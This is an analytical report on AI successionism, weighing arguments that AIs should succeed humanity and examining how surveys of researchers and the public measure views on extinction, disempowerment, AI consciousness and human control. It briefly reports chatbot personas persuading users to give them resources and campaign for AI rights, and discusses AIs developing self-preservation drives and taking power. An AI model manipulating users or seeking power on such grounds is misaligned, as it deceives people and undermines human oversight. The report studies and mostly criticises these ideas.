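The argument depends most on this premise, which is also the least plausible of the three. A neighbour does not gain a right to your house just because they would enjoy it more than you do. Most people think that ownership, promises and consent limit what anyone may do, even when ignoring them really would produce a better overall outcome.

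Kulveit applies this to succession, arguing that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring it about are force and trickery, neither of which makes it right. Kulveit adds that people alive today have no moral right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them.

There are two decent replies to the consent objection. One is that every generation makes enormous decisions for later ones without asking them, so a strict demand for consent would forbid nearly everything. This is true, but most such decisions leave later generations able to change course, and extinction does not. The other is that succession could be gentle, with people coming to admire their AIs, choosing to have fewer children, and leaving the world to the machines over several centuries. If people chose this freely and with good information, the consent objection would be much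 weaker.

The choice might not be free, and a vote to hand over the world would mean little if the AIs that stood to gain had talked people into it. Kulveit points out that some personas of GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot from OpenAI, have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive, whether or not they deserve what they ask for.

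Page wants to let the best minds win, which avoids the question of consent by leaving the outcome to competition. But winning shows only which minds are more powerful. A cruel or unconscious AI could win as easily as a wise one, and Price is fair to say that this part of the view resembles "might makes right."

Even if AIs should have whatever they can make best use of, human extinction wouldn't follow. The universe has so many stars that leaving one planet to humans would take almost nothing from the successors, so Sutton's condition, that humans are holding the universe back, would almost never be met. A successionist might answer that humans with a veto over everything could hold it back a great deal. But that is a reason to remove the veto, and billions of people could go on living without one. At most, the argument supports AI control. The further claim, "even if humans die out", needs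 a separate defence that its advocates rarely attempt.

### The argument from inevitability

Some people say that AI will replace us whatever anyone does, without addressing whether that would be good. Hanson, in the Info-Tech Research Group interview, treats replacement as a possible part of civilisation's natural evolution. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make a related claim about technology in an essay that Kulveit quotes. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. Their claim is about the arrival of the technology and need not be read as a defence of human extinction.

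Even if AI will inevitably succeed humanity, that doesn't mean it should. Everyone will die, and murder is still wrong. Succession is also much less certain than death, because it depends on what developers and governments do. Each company may be right that its rivals would carry on without it, but that doesn't mean they couldn't all stop together, and believing they can't makes them less likely to try.

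A better version of the argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if succession really can't be prevented, it makes sense to work on getting a good successor. This is sound advice on that assumption, and the lab employee whom Ruxandra Teslo quotes seems to reason in a similar way. But it gives no reason to be glad about succession or to bring it forward.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If the outcome is fixed, it makes no difference whether the public agrees that AIs deserve the future. Faggella's events make more sense if persuasion can still affect the outcome.

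### Kulveit's explanation of why the view spreads

Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that this argument, weak as it is, attracts intelligent people because it relieves discomfort. He lists several sources of that discomfort: the tension of building something that one knows may be dangerous, sadness at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, fear of ending up on the wrong side of history, and the conflict between warnings about AI and the reasonable belief that technology usually makes life better.

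On this account, people constantly recombine old ideas, and the combinations that ease the discomfort spread whether or not they are true. The ones that succeed among AI developers will be those in which the developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism has all three features, and it draws on contempt for human failings, past campaigns against racism, the image of AIs as children and stories of unstoppable progress. Chatbots may now help it spread too, because some of the personas that hold users' attention claim to be conscious and talk of partnership between humans and AI. Company training works against this by steering AIs towards seeming harmless and content.

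Kulveit says successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. A developer can also decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Those beliefs are easier to defend to family, so the theory gives no reason to expect that many developers are successionists.

Explaining why someone believes something doesn't show that the belief is false. People may believe in a dangerous AI future partly because it is exciting to know a terrible secret, but their reasons could still be good. If a flattering motive were enough to refute a belief, we would have to reject almost every belief about AI.

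The explanation for a belief does matter when a person has little else to go on. If someone would have believed in succession whether or not it was a good idea, their belief is no evidence that it is. Kulveit argues that ethics is especially prone to this problem, because philosophy can produce plausible arguments for almost any conclusion and most people can't tell which ones are sound. An engineer who adopts successionism after years of building AI should therefore re-examine the arguments for it with some suspicion, and a safety researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous should do the same with the arguments that it is.

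The theory also fits some successionists better than others. Guilt about building dangerous AI is an unlikely motive for Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988, when hardly anyone working on AI expected it to become dangerous in their lifetime. This is compatible with Kulveit's theory, which concerns why an old idea is spreading now. Testing the theory would require surveying the same developers more than once, to see whether those who moved to frontier work became more favourable to succession than those who stayed away.

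## What the large expert surveys measure, and how wording changes the answers

When journalists cite a number for AI researchers' views on the end of humanity, it usually comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The organisers ask researchers to forecast how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, but not whether that would be wrong, so ESPAI can't show how many researchers favour succession. It is still useful here because the organisers put similar questions to different people in different words, and the answers sometimes differed a great deal.

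### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 took part. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and emailed every author whose address they could find. About 18,500 emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

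The organisers tried to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They offered $50 to a small group, saw that more people replied, and extended the offer to everyone. They also used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Most groups had replied at similar rates, but people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This matters for anyone interested in the companies that build frontier systems, although industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, 5%.

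Critics suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to reply. Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts answers that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is a good defence of the median, which a few extra worried respondents would barely change, but not of findings about a small share of respondents.

Each ESPAI respondent saw only some of the questions. For several topics, the organisers wrote two or three versions of a question and randomly assigned each respondent one of them. The groups should then hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

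### A scale with no place for successionists

Every respondent answered one question about how AI will turn out. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percentage points among five kinds of long-run impact "on humanity", ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023, the median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

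A researcher who hopes that conscious AIs will replace humanity has no obvious place on this scale. The words "on humanity" and the example of extinction suggest "extremely bad", but a researcher who thinks of AIs as humanity's children might count their flourishing as ours and choose "extremely good". Two successionists with the same hopes could therefore choose opposite answers, and one would look like a pessimist and the other like an ordinary optimist.

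Respondents also estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Handoverists want aligned AIs in charge for the sake of human welfare, so a handoverist who expects benevolent AIs to govern forever could consistently put 80% on human flourishing in one question and 80% on disempowerment in the other.

A researcher could look for respondents who don't mind disempowerment, because the organisers have published their anonymised data and nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. There are probably few. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, while 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. A few people who don't mind disempowerment may account for some of the gap. The format may also contribute, since respondents divided their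 points among five outcomes when rating the chance of an extremely bad one, but gave a single number for extinction or disempowerment.

ESPAI came closest to asking about values in 2023, when 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The scenario in which powerful AI systems "with the wrong goals" leave people with less say in decisions ranked tenth by the share of respondents who thought it deserved "extreme concern". Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the ratings don't separate the two, so the low rank doesn't show that researchers are relaxed about losing control. The phrase "with the wrong goals" also makes the ratings harder to interpret, since a successionist who wants AIs with the right goals in charge could be as concerned as anyone.

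### Three versions of the extinction question

The organisers wrote three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. These are the results for 2023.

| Event whose probability respondents estimated | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 51% | 10% |
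| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

AI Impacts had already used the general and control versions in 2022, with about 150 people each, and got the same medians of 5% and 10%, respectively. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the 10% figure "weirdly more" than the 5% figure.

This is weird because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to end humanity. Criminals could also tell a perfectly obedient AI to design a plague. Every catastrophe that fits the control version also fits the general one, so anyone who gives the control version 10% should give the general version at least 10%.

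No individual broke this rule, because nobody answered both versions. Grace suggested that the difference might reflect which respondents happened to get which question, as the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 figures support this. People tend to give round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%, and a group's median jumps from 5% to 10% once half its members say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did so for the general version and 51% for the control version. That gap of four percentage points was enough to double the median, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in ten.

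Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The control version came out higher in both years. It should have come out clearly lower, unless respondents think that almost any AI catastrophe would be a loss of control. Another possibility is that naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people judged a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Mentioning "human inability to control" AI may have the same effect as mentioning the earthquake.

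The wording also affects how people read the results. In the 2022 post, Grace used "x-risk" (existential risk) for the control version and "extinction" for the general one, though both versions contain the same phrase about extinction or disempowerment. A reader commented on the post that the two medians hadn't seemed surprising at first, because existential risk is the broader category. After the 2023 round, Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines the general version's number with the control version's wording.

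AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people contacted responded. The 1,489 answers on the chance of extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in what is evidently the same survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

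SMARTmania doesn't specify which version of the question produced the 10%, so the figure doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried in a year. If it came from the control version, the median hasn't changed since 2022. If it came from the general version, the median could have doubled because a few more people in every hundred answered 10% instead of 5%.

AI Impacts added "disempowerment" to cover futures that would effectively end humanity while leaving some people alive. It acknowledges that, as a result, it doesn't know how much of a respondent's 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind.

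### Tasks, jobs and dates

ESPAI's biggest wording effect concerns automation. In 2023 the organisers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their date was 2116. Because jobs consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

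Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, offer several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question was about what would be feasible.

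The form of the answer also affects the forecast. The organisers asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and others how likely it was to arrive within a given number of years. Respondents who supplied years thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who supplied probabilities.

One change in wording made no detectable difference. When the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave half the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems. By contrast, Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and co-authors in which some college graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their own answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost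 a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines ESPAI, because a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for the median, but it doesn't explain why ordinary graduates' answers differed so much between the two methods. One possible reason is that many people have no settled estimate to report. Many developers may also have no settled opinion about succession.

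### Van Erven's objection and Grace's reply

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He adds that the questions leave unclear what the imagined AI can do and when, and that this vagueness distracts from harms that are already happening. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

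Van Erven is right that a probability without a mechanism is a poor guide to what will happen, and AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. But Grace uses the probability as evidence of opinion, and answers to a vague question are enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Van Erven's complaint would be much more damaging to a question about whether developers approve of AI succeeding humanity. A forecaster can add up the chances of all the ways AI might end humanity, but approval can't be added up like that, because a developer may welcome one kind of succession and dread another. The answer to a general question will therefore depend on which kind comes to mind.

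Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the ESPAI questions and declined to answer them, partly because some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. A survey on succession would have to assume even more, and would probably lose more people like Dietterich, leaving respondents who find the premise reasonable.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

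A group at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that ESPAI's questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and exclude other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, a rate of 4.3%. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey.

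One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team read the answers and sorted them into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It shows that few researchers name extinction as their main worry, but it doesn't contradict ESPAI. A researcher can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here.

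The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but counted worries about AI that isn't aligned with human interests under alignment and control (4.0%), and disempowerment in its own category (1.0%). Together the three come to at most 8.4%, which would rank fourth on the list. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement and that more people worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI than about existential risk.

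A question about people's main worry is poorly suited to studying succession, because people don't worry about things they want. A successionist might be among the 1.0% whose main worry was that AI progress would slow down or stall, or the 1.4% who said that nothing worried them. But someone can look forward to AI succeeding humanity and still worry most about privacy today. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the other 97% are content for AI to take over or oppose it, and most of them probably weren't thinking about it when they answered.

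### Tools and agents

Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, on how much they agreed with nine statements. Field distilled the statements from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews, with help from the chatbot Claude.

Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of all respondents agreed), that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35% of all respondents) and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated (43%). People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51% of all respondents) and that technical researchers should be concerned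 about catastrophic risks (77%).

Field's phrase "two world views" is probably too strong. Field treated beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so many people must hold a mixture of the two views. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and they were much more sceptical than the other respondents about simply turning AIs off.

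Even a loose division between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent matters for survey questions about succession. "Should AI control the future?" makes little sense to someone who thinks AI will always be a tool, and that person may answer a different question, such as whether governments should use more software. A colleague who sees AI as an agent will take the question to be about handing power to another kind of being, so if both say no, they are rejecting different things.

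A successionist almost has to view AI as an agent, but holding that view isn't a sign of successionism. Field also asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare people should care about, and 57% agreed. Field calls this belief nearly unrelated to the others, yet its correlation with expecting AIs to develop drives for self-preservation was 0.33, well above the threshold for a link. So developers who think AI might resist us are also somewhat more inclined to think it could matter for its own sake. They might conclude either that AI is too dangerous to build or that it deserves to inherit the world.

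Field also tested whether a different argument would change people's minds. Respondents read one of three warnings about advanced technology, or a neutral news article about AI, and rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, and no passage had a clearly larger effect than another. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

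### One question in five versions

The following invented example, with four developers, shows how much a result can depend on wording even when everyone answers honestly and nobody's opinion changes.

- Asha expects AI to take power this century and thinks it will be a catastrophe.
- Ben expects it too, and wants aligned AIs to govern because he thinks people would live better.
- Carla believes that conscious AIs would be better heirs to the universe than humans, even if humans died out. She doesn't expect them for several centuries, and wouldn't help today's companies because she thinks they would build the wrong kind.
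- David expects AI to take power and could live with it, but would rather that humans stayed in charge.

| Statement | Asha | Ben | Carla | David | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems will hold most of the power in the world by 2100. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 75% |
| I could accept a world in which AI systems hold most of the power. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| AI systems should hold most of the power. | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
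| AI systems should replace humanity, even if humans die out. | No | No | Yes | No | 25% |
| I would help bring this about. | No | No | No | No | 0% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that three-quarters of these four developers expect AI to rule, or that none of them would help AI replace humanity. The two reports would give readers very different impressions of the group.

The top two statements both get 75%, but from different people. Asha agrees with the forecast but can't accept the outcome, and Carla takes the opposite view on both. A pollster who counted everyone who agreed with the forecast as a successionist would include Asha, who dreads AI rule, and miss Carla, the only successionist in the group.

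The result for the last statement depends on what "this" refers to, which here is replacing humanity. If the pollster had put the statement right after "AI systems should hold most of the power", Ben would have agreed, and the figure would be 25%.

### "Replace", "control", "successor" and "extinction"

Key words in real questionnaires can also be ambiguous. "Replace" can refer to jobs or to the human species, and those two meanings are much further apart than "tasks" and "occupations", the wordings that led to such different dates in ESPAI. A pollster who wants to know about the species has to mention it explicitly.

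"Control" is even more ambiguous, because surveys use it for at least three relationships. In ESPAI, it refers to humans controlling AI systems. Max Tegmark's online poll was about who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause "the downfall of humanity" by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper defined this as extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of human control over the future.

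If people had come to depend on all their machines, they could give up control of the future and still be able to switch off any particular one. Svenska Dagbladet's definition also includes a moral judgment, that losing control would be a downfall. A handoverist might expect humans to lose control of the future but would never call it a downfall, so they have to accept the newspaper's judgment or give a misleadingly low number.

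"Successor" has the opposite bias because it suggests an orderly and legitimate handover, as when a company's founder retires and a chosen successor takes over. "Should humanity have a worthy successor?" will probably get more agreement than "Should AI take over from humanity?", and "worthy" makes it hard to say no. "Successor" also covers altered humans, so transhumanists could agree too.

"Extinction" leaves open how people die out, though it looks like the clearest of the four. A respondent may picture a massacre, or a population that shrinks because people prefer not to have children. Surveyors also tend to combine it with another outcome, which in ESPAI and Svenska Dagbladet is a loss of power or control. That makes sense for measuring catastrophic risk, but in a poll on succession it would hide the most important distinction. Ben, who favours AI rule but rejects extinction, could not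 express both views in answer to a single combined question.

### "If the AIs are conscious" and "if humans consent"

Adding a condition to a question can make it more precise but its result easier to misread. Suppose the pollster in the invented example changes the third statement to "AI systems should hold most of the power if people freely agree to it". Asha thinks AI rule will be a catastrophe mainly because nobody will have asked the public, so she now agrees with the statement. David prefers human rule but wouldn't overrule everyone else, so he agrees too. Support rises from 50% to 100%, but Asha still thinks people will never freely agree to AI rule, and she opposes what she expects to happen as much as before.

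People also assume conditions that the question doesn't state. Carla agreed that AIs should replace humanity because she assumed they would be conscious. If the pollster adds "whether or not the AIs are conscious", she disagrees, and support falls from 25% to zero. The pollster would need to ask a follow-up question to learn what she had assumed.

When respondents accept AI succession only under some condition, a pollster can ask separately how likely they think that condition is. Two people might both accept succession by conscious AIs, but if one thinks the AIs now in development will almost certainly be conscious and the other puts the chance at 1%, they have very different attitudes to current research. The question also has to state the condition precisely. "If humans consent" could mean a majority vote or the agreement of every living person, and a respondent who would accept succession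 with unanimous agreement might not accept it after a majority vote.

ESPAI's control version is a partial test of one of these words, though it also changed the cause of the catastrophe and measured a forecast rather than support for succession. To test how wording affects that support, a pollster could simply assign developers at random to different versions of the question. Each group would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% support. Five versions would take about 2,150 people, fewer than answered ESPAI in 2023.

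## Developers and the public compared on AI consciousness, AI rights and human control

AI researchers seem no more eager than the American public to free conscious AIs from control. When both groups answered the same question in May 2024, 29% of researchers and 33% of the public agreed that such AIs should be able to act freely. The two groups differed much more on whether anyone should build conscious AIs. Neither group was asked who should control the future, and the polls in which Americans say they want to keep AI under human control did not include a comparable sample of developers.

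### Why consciousness matters to the case for succession

The main argument for succession depends on AIs having lives of value, and most of its defenders think this requires experiences such as pleasure and pain. Some philosophers who want humanity to survive also think a successor's value depends on its mind. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value as "sentient, conscious and rational entities" and that we should save them from extinction. They consider artificial successors only as a fallback, in case something like an incurable virus nearly wipes out humanity. The successor would have to preserve humanity's value and pass it on, which would be hard for a machine that felt nothing.

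Someone who is certain that no machine will ever have experiences has little reason to accept the main argument for successionism. There are exceptions, such as the researcher at the New York symposium who was content for the human spirit to live on in AIs that had learned from our writing. But expecting AIs to be conscious doesn't make someone a successionist, because they can believe that conscious AIs would matter morally without believing that those AIs should be in charge.

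### Moral status without power

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Kicking a dog is wrong because it harms the dog, so dogs have moral status, but nobody concludes that they should vote. Even though a child's life matters as much as an adult's, parents choose the child's school and no country lets six-year-olds vote.

A successionist can fairly reply that animals and children lack power because they would use it badly, whereas a superintelligent AI would use it better than we do. These two cases therefore show only that moral status isn't enough to justify having power. But competence isn't enough either, since a Norwegian economist on holiday in Japan gets no say in the Japanese budget, even if she understands it better than most Japanese voters.

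A more serious worry is that protecting a group without giving it power often fails. Nearly everyone says that animals deserve protection, yet billions of them live on factory farms. Opponents of women's suffrage argued that husbands and fathers already looked after women's interests. A conscious AI would have good reason to distrust a similar promise and, unlike an animal, could explain why. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gave this difference as a reason the public may find AIs' claims to moral status persuasive.

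This is an argument for giving conscious AIs a way to defend themselves, such as access to the courts or perhaps even a vote. But a vote would give them only an equal share of control, while successionists want AIs to have the final say.

Because software can be copied, giving AIs an equal share of the vote could give them the final say. If a country has 100 million human voters and a company runs 150 million copies of a conscious AI, one vote each would give the AIs 60% of the vote. People who support AI voting rights could therefore bring about AI rule without wanting it, unless they also settle how to count copies.

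### How researchers and the public answered the same questions

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults between 8 and 30 May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The researchers had all published in 2022 at a major AI conference or in a leading machine-learning journal. Invitations reached 9,407 researchers, and 6.2% took part. The emails offered a $50 voucher and described the survey only as related to AI, so the topic of machine consciousness can't have attracted enthusiasts. The public sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

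Of the researchers, 78% worked or studied at universities and only 17.5% worked in industry. Dreksler and colleagues say their results may not apply to the people who develop frontier systems, and suggest surveying those developers separately.

The survey defined subjective experience as having a perspective of one's own, from which one can perceive things and feel pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI with such experiences would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The median researcher gave 1%, 25% and 70%, and the public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Other respondents gave years instead, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, although these respondents could not answer "never". All respondents also estimated the chance that such an AI would never exist, and the median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public.

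These forecasts are a problem for anyone who wants to hand control to AI soon. The 25% is the chance that at least one conscious AI will exist by 2034, so the chance that the particular AIs in charge are conscious can't be higher. Both groups' median estimate was that, if a conscious AI existed, there would be a 60% chance that we could tell. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of a recognisably conscious AI by 2034 at 15%.

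Most researchers also thought AIs could do powerful things without feeling anything. Some 86% said an AI could accumulate vast wealth as well as a skilled human without having experiences, and 76% said the same about helping to run a political campaign. The public agreed by smaller majorities, 75% and 61%.

AI researchers also gave intelligence less moral weight than the public did. Dreksler and colleagues asked how much various capacities contribute to a being's deserving moral consideration, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Researchers gave intelligence an average of 1.6 and the public gave it 2.4, while both groups gave subjective experience about 2.65.

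### Protections, rights and freedom from control

Respondents next had to assume they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, and say how people should treat it. The table shows the share of each group who agreed somewhat or strongly.

| The AI should... | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% |
| receive care and protection, as pets do | 48% | 55% |
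| receive the same respect and treatment as other people | 43% | 49% |
| have "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates | 35% | 49% |
| have some civil and political rights, such as citizenship or voting | 29% | 36% |
| have the autonomy to act freely and not be under others' control | 29% | 33% |
| be accountable for its actions | 74% | 77% |
| have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 81% | 85% |

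Only the gap between researchers and the public on computing rights remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Dreksler and colleagues made. Both groups supported legal protection for AI more than political rights, much as people protect animals and children without giving them political power. Among researchers, 57% supported legal protection and 29% supported political rights.

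The statement about acting freely comes closest to the subject of succession. Among researchers, 29% agreed with it, including 9% who agreed strongly, but they aren't all successionists. Adults can be free from others' control in this sense without governing a country, and a respondent could want conscious AIs to have the same freedom while humans still decide the future. Most successionists would presumably agree with the statement, though one who wants only a worthy successor in charge might not want to free every AI that can feel.

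Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For animals, 91% of researchers and 91% of the public agreed. For AIs with subjective experience, 46% of researchers and 43% of the public agreed, and for AIs without it, 12% and 22% did. Some respondents probably didn't take "for their own sake" very literally, because nearly half of each sample also agreed about business corporations, which feel nothing.

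### Whether to build conscious AIs

The groups disagreed much more on what developers and governments should do about AIs with subjective experience. Each respondent rated seven statements chosen at random from a set of fourteen, which included these six.

| Statement | Researchers agreeing | Public agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build them. | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should actively try to build them. | 41% | 27% |
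| Developers should implement safeguards now. | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should ban them. | 15% | 31% |
| Governments should pass regulation now. | 41% | 66% |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without experiences. | 46% | 59% |

All six gaps are statistically significant. Wanting developers to try to build conscious AIs, as 41% of researchers do, is different from wanting to obey those AIs.

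Opposition to building conscious AIs is also hard to interpret, because some people may fear for humanity while others may fear that the AIs would suffer. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the support for regulation and safeguards comes from each concern.

### What Americans say about human control

In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 US adults what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an "extremely" or "very" important priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Russian news agency Interfax reported the exact figure as 81%, with 5% calling it unimportant (*Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*). Democrats (86%) and Republicans (82%) barely differed. The poll's margin of error is 2.9 percentage points.

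This is strong evidence that Americans like the idea of human control, but "control" could mean an off switch, a law or the final say over civilisation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), worried mostly about self-driving trucks taking his job, but also mentioned *The Terminator*. Respondents could also call every priority on the list very important, so they didn't have to give anything up by choosing human control. The 5% who called human control unimportant don't necessarily want AI to take over. Some may think it never could, or that the matter is none of the government's business.

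Fewer people mention control when a survey doesn't prompt them. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 17% of those gave concerns about people's ability to control AI as a main reason. That is about 10% of all adults, though Pew didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium to explain why.

For a much larger survey published by Anthropic (2026), the pollster YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The published results include no question about who should control the future. Given a list of twenty possible harms, 64% of respondents were worried about job losses. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue". Asked to pick the three measures that would do most to ensure AI is developed in humanity's interest, 47%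 chose making AI companies legally liable for harm and 27% chose slowing development for safety.

Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who had to choose leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. This is consistent with AP-NORC's 81%, since people can want human control very much and still worry more about their jobs. But it suggests that many people endorse control as a priority when a pollster mentions it and otherwise don't think about it much.

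Americans are clearer that they don't want AI companies in control. Only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share of any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that technology companies came fourth when people said who should determine how advanced AI is developed, behind scientific organisations and government regulators.

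### Handing power to AI

The public's answers about giving AI power vary widely. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten US adults would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. Around half (45% to 54%) wanted no AI involved in such decisions.

Yet Rasmussen Reports (2025) found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, commissioned the poll of 1,496 people, which also found that 35% would let AI control the world's largest militaries (The Washington Times, 2025).

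The surveys seem to show that young voters trust AI with nuclear weapons while the wider public wouldn't trust it with a car loan. The age difference may explain some of this, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. Before asking about lawmakers, Rasmussen Reports told people that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians and officials, and asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. In its question about militaries, AI had "the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war". Respondents may have been expressing opposition to Congress and war rather than trust in AI. The Rutgers researchers, by contrast, asked about decisions that could affect the respondent personally.

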